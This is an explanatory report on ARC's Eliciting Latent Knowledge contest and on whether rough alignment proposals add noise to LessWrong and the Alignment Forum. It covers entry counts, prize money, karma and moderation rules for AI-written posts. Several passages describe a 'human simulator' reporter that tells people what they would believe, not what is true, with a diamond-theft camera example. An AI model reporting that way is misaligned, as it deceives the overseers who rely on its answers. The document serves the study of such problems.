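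In April 2026, Filan publicly invited people to attempt a related task, under the title "My unsupervised elicitation challenge". Two months earlier, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had acknowledged in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that unsupervised elicitation methods had improved accuracy on a wide variety of tasks, as had training on easy tasks in the hope that truthful answers carry over to hard ones. But they argued that the datasets used to evaluate both approaches differ from many real-world ones in ways that could make the results look too good.

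## Do rough proposals add noise to the forum?

The complaint against rough posts is that they shift work from authors to readers. An author can write up an idea in an evening, but every reader then has to work out what it means, whether someone has already tried it, and where it fails. Authors who expect strangers to find the flaws have less reason to look for them. Several may post the same idea because none of them searched for it first. Readers also have limited time, so weak posts take attention from better ones.

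Nobody seems to have published a complaint that the ELK posts added noise to the forum. ELK's critics mostly questioned the problem itself or ARC's focus on the worst case, not the habit of posting unfinished answers.

The clearest complaints come from the people who run LessWrong, and they concern alignment posts in general. In 2023, after a surge of new users interested in AI, the moderator Raemon announced tighter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Newcomers' opinions on AI would get much more scrutiny than their opinions on most other topics, simply because so many newcomers were writing about AI. In a draft notice for people whose posts they rejected, the moderators said they could not let "cutting-edge content get submerged" under posts by people who hadn't caught up. They also began a list of common mistakes. One was to propose an AI that does nothing, which amounts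 to "a very expensive rock" and doesn't stop other people from building AIs that do things. Another was to tell the AI in plain English to do something helpful without describing how to make it obey.

One LessWrong commenter argued more harshly that ideas are easy to come up with, and that nobody can tell whether outsiders' sketches improve on existing methods, because outsiders can't run large training experiments or look inside the strongest models. This objection applies only partly to ELK posts, because readers could test an idea against ARC's published counterexamples without a training run. Another user wanted a similar checklist for every alignment proposal, and compared it to cosmology, where anyone with a new theory of the universe should first have to say how much hydrogen and helium it predicts.

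Some people with rough ideas worried about adding noise themselves. *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* came from someone who kept having ideas without the time to think them through, and could either post them half-baked or not at all. To avoid what it called "spam", the post opened a single thread where everyone could leave such ideas, so readers who weren't interested had only one post to skip.

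### What the 197 entries contained

ARC awarded 32 prizes. At least 16 percent of the 197 entries met its standard for a prize and another 12 percent got an honorable mention, so at most 72 percent earned nothing. The share of winners could be higher than 16 percent because a prize could cover several proposals. In the first round, an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 for more than one. The prizes averaged about $7,800, not counting honorable mentions. In total, ARC paid $274,000, or about $1,400 per entry.

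Early entries won more money on average. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC paid $70,000 for the first 30 proposals it judged, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that round, as it appears to, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. This fits the complaint that quality falls as volume rises, but it isn't strong evidence, because later entrants had more counterexamples to answer.

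The submissions repeated each other a lot. ARC needed only about sixteen headings to cover roughly 90 percent of them, or about eleven entries per heading. It lists 29 individuals or teams under the main families of prizewinning proposals, counting Karnofsky twice because he appears in two. Sixteen of the 29 are in the family of proposals that make the reporter useful to a second AI.

Some entries repeated ideas that ARC had already addressed in its original report. One was to train several reporters and keep those that agree with each other. This helps only if some of them are already honest, and ARC thought getting even one honest reporter would be most of the achievement. Other entrants proposed extra sensors, or AI assistants to help people label the data.

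The contest also produced less common ideas, such as requiring the reporter to be continuous. ARC named only Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, for this one. A robber might put a screen in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage doesn't show it happening. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. A human simulator's answer about the diamond switches from "gone" on the first nine attempts to "safe" on the tenth. Training could penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

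ARC broke the idea of penalizing sudden jumps in a reporter's answers by asking how to measure a small change in the predictor. A predictor might store what it knows as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the predictor very little but greatly changes what the sentence describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to jump, and a human simulator's might look smoother. This failure is more useful than another proposal for extra cameras, because anyone who later tries a similar penalty knows they have to define a small change.

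A few entries like this could justify ARC's reading many repeats, because it had invited the entries and was looking for people to hire as well as ideas. Forum readers had no such reason to read them all.

### How much of this reached the forum

Forum readers never saw most of the entries, because entrants sent them privately to ARC. This privacy may also explain some of the repetition, since entrants could not check what others had submitted. In a comment on the first-round results, Dalrymple looked forward to seeing the proposals and counterexamples published so that people could build on one another's ideas "in the open".

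LessWrong's ELK tag page gives a rough measure of what did become public. On 15 June 2026 it listed a little over 100 posts. Nine of those not by ARC had "proposal", "submission" (or "sub") or "idea" in the title. One of these, with 19 points, is Hudson's explanation of Demski's proposal. Four more posts appear to offer a method without using any of those words in the title: Maxwell's post on hypothetical sensors, Demski's "ELK Thought Dump", Cunningham's second post about note-taking, and a post on improving the "circuit prior". The count misses proposals in comments, untagged posts, and posts with less obvious titles.

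| Posts under the ELK tag, 15 June 2026 | Number | Lowest karma | Median karma | Highest karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by ARC or Christiano | 9 | 53 | 104 | 230 |
| Titles with "proposal", "submission" or "idea" | 9 | 2 | 16 | 37 |
| The same nine plus four others offering a method | 13 | 2 | 19 | 61 |

Twelve of the thirteen proposals appeared between December 2021 and September 2022. That is about 6 percent of the number of contest entries (197), though not all twelve were entries. In March 2022, the busiest month, four appeared, so a reader who found them all worthless would have had about one a week to skip.

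The rough proposals also didn't stop readers from finding other work. The highest-scoring post under the tag, with 244, is about a method for finding latent knowledge in language models without using human labels. ARC's original report is second with 230, and Marius Hobbhahn's summary of it for newcomers has 70.

Readers gave the rough proposals much less karma than ARC's posts, but karma doesn't measure how much time they lost on a post before closing it without voting. ARC also had the advantage of a well-known founder and cash prizes to announce, and some users' votes count for more than others'. Karma isn't a reliable guide to ARC's own judgment either. The prizewinning entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar had 21 points, and Cunningham's two posts about note-taking, the design behind another winning entry, had 6 and 17. Wentworth's hacky ideas had 37.

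### What authors and other readers gained

The entrants who described their effort had put substantial work into their proposals. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including reading the report. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had talked about AI safety with Christiano and others for a long time. Halfway through, he did not think he was on track to win anything. His proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible, but he wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the problem well enough to argue about its details, and he thought he had managed that.

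This is a good argument for entering a contest but a weaker one for posting publicly. Karnofsky could have learned most of what he did by thinking about the problem and sending his ideas to ARC. Only his questions in the comments needed an audience, and other readers benefited from the answers.

By contrast, ARC sent a pseudonymous newcomer a few short comments on the experience of taking part but none on the proposal itself, and did not answer a follow-up message. The newcomer had set out to see where about 100 hours of thought on alignment would lead. In March 2022, they posted the whole entry on LessWrong and asked whether it was "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused for anyone to refute.

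Three people replied to the newcomer's entry. One pointed out that it had reduced the vault to a few yes-or-no values, leaving the AI no pattern to extend from simple cases to complicated ones. Another thought ARC's silence meant very little. The third found several assumptions confusing, but after a long exchange, this reader and the newcomer discovered that they agreed on a central point. The newcomer had been trying to prove that nobody could solve the problem without relaxing some of its assumptions, and the reader had taken that for granted from the start.

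This case supports both sides of the noise argument. Strangers spent their time working through a confusing post whose main claim was obvious to at least one of them. But the newcomer got a specific explanation of what was wrong, which ARC had not provided, and readers could choose whether to take part. ARC warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, so entrants learned little from a private rejection.

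The contest also made later posts easier to read, because people already knew terms like "human simulator". In a review of the contest, one contestant described weekend retreats about ELK and conversations about training strategies over lunch and dinner. The contestant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The contestant also thought that having so many newcomers work on one problem may have reduced independent thinking about alignment, a downside that counting posts would not reveal. Many newcomers were also unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan, or whether solving it would solve alignment as a whole.

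Scott Viteri's comment is still the best evidence that a rough public idea can help someone else. Dalrymple won $5,000 and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of it for the comment, which he believed ARC did. That share, $1,250, is more than ARC paid for an honorable mention. But it is only one winner's estimate of how much a comment helped him, and nobody has counted the comments that didn't help anyone.

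### How the sites screen posts

A rough post by an outsider did not automatically reach the Alignment Forum in 2022. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) describes a group of about 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Anyone else could submit a post, and the administrators promised to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they rejected it. In the meantime the post appeared on LessWrong, where the administrators could see how readers responded. The Forum's site still describes the same basic arrangement.

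This screening doesn't exclude unfinished work. The Forum welcomes any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. A comment under the FAQ says the Forum aims to be a "very high signal-to-noise place", even if that means missing some good posts. Others have complained that the process is too closed. An administrator replying to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* confirmed that the Forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to choose whom to invite.

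LessWrong is more open, but since 2023 its moderators have asked more of newcomers. They compared a first post to an admissions essay and advised authors to make the main point clear in about three sentences. People with a record on the site have more freedom, and one moderator still wanted them to post rough thoughts freely in Shortform, a section for brief notes. The same moderator observed that a newcomer's post might not be very interesting even if it took a lot of effort. By this standard, Wentworth could post hacky ideas more easily than a stranger could post the same text.

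AI-written text has since made the reading problem much larger. One user estimated that 20 to 30 posts a day were co-written by AI. In all of March 2022, there were four recognizable ELK proposals. In March 2025, LessWrong asked people who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to vouch for everything in the post. The moderators later barred first-time writers from including any AI text.

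LessWrong's moderators tightened the policy again in March 2026. The site now requires authors to put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in labeled blocks, and it automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. This check used to apply mainly to new users but now covers established ones too. The moderators' main reason was that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author shouldn't have to admit that a chatbot wrote the sentence. A commenter added that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work", and AI removes most of that work. Earlier critics of rough posts assumed that authors spent too little effort compared with readers, and a chatbot can reduce the author's effort to a few minutes.

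Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up, and edits the result. He worried that a label would make readers dismiss careful work. The moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was fine and that their detector would not have flagged the posts he cited. They were reluctant to let authors decide whether a text still expressed their own views, because even experienced users had often misjudged this.

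LessWrong can reject a post under its rules without anyone considering the argument. *Can AI Achieve What We Never Could?* argues that alignment research wrongly assumes people can turn human values into a formal system. Its author, who is not an alignment researcher, invited rigorous criticism and named AI as a co-author. LessWrong rejected it automatically for containing AI-assisted writing. The 2026 policy allows people to post arguments they developed with a model's help if they write the text themselves.
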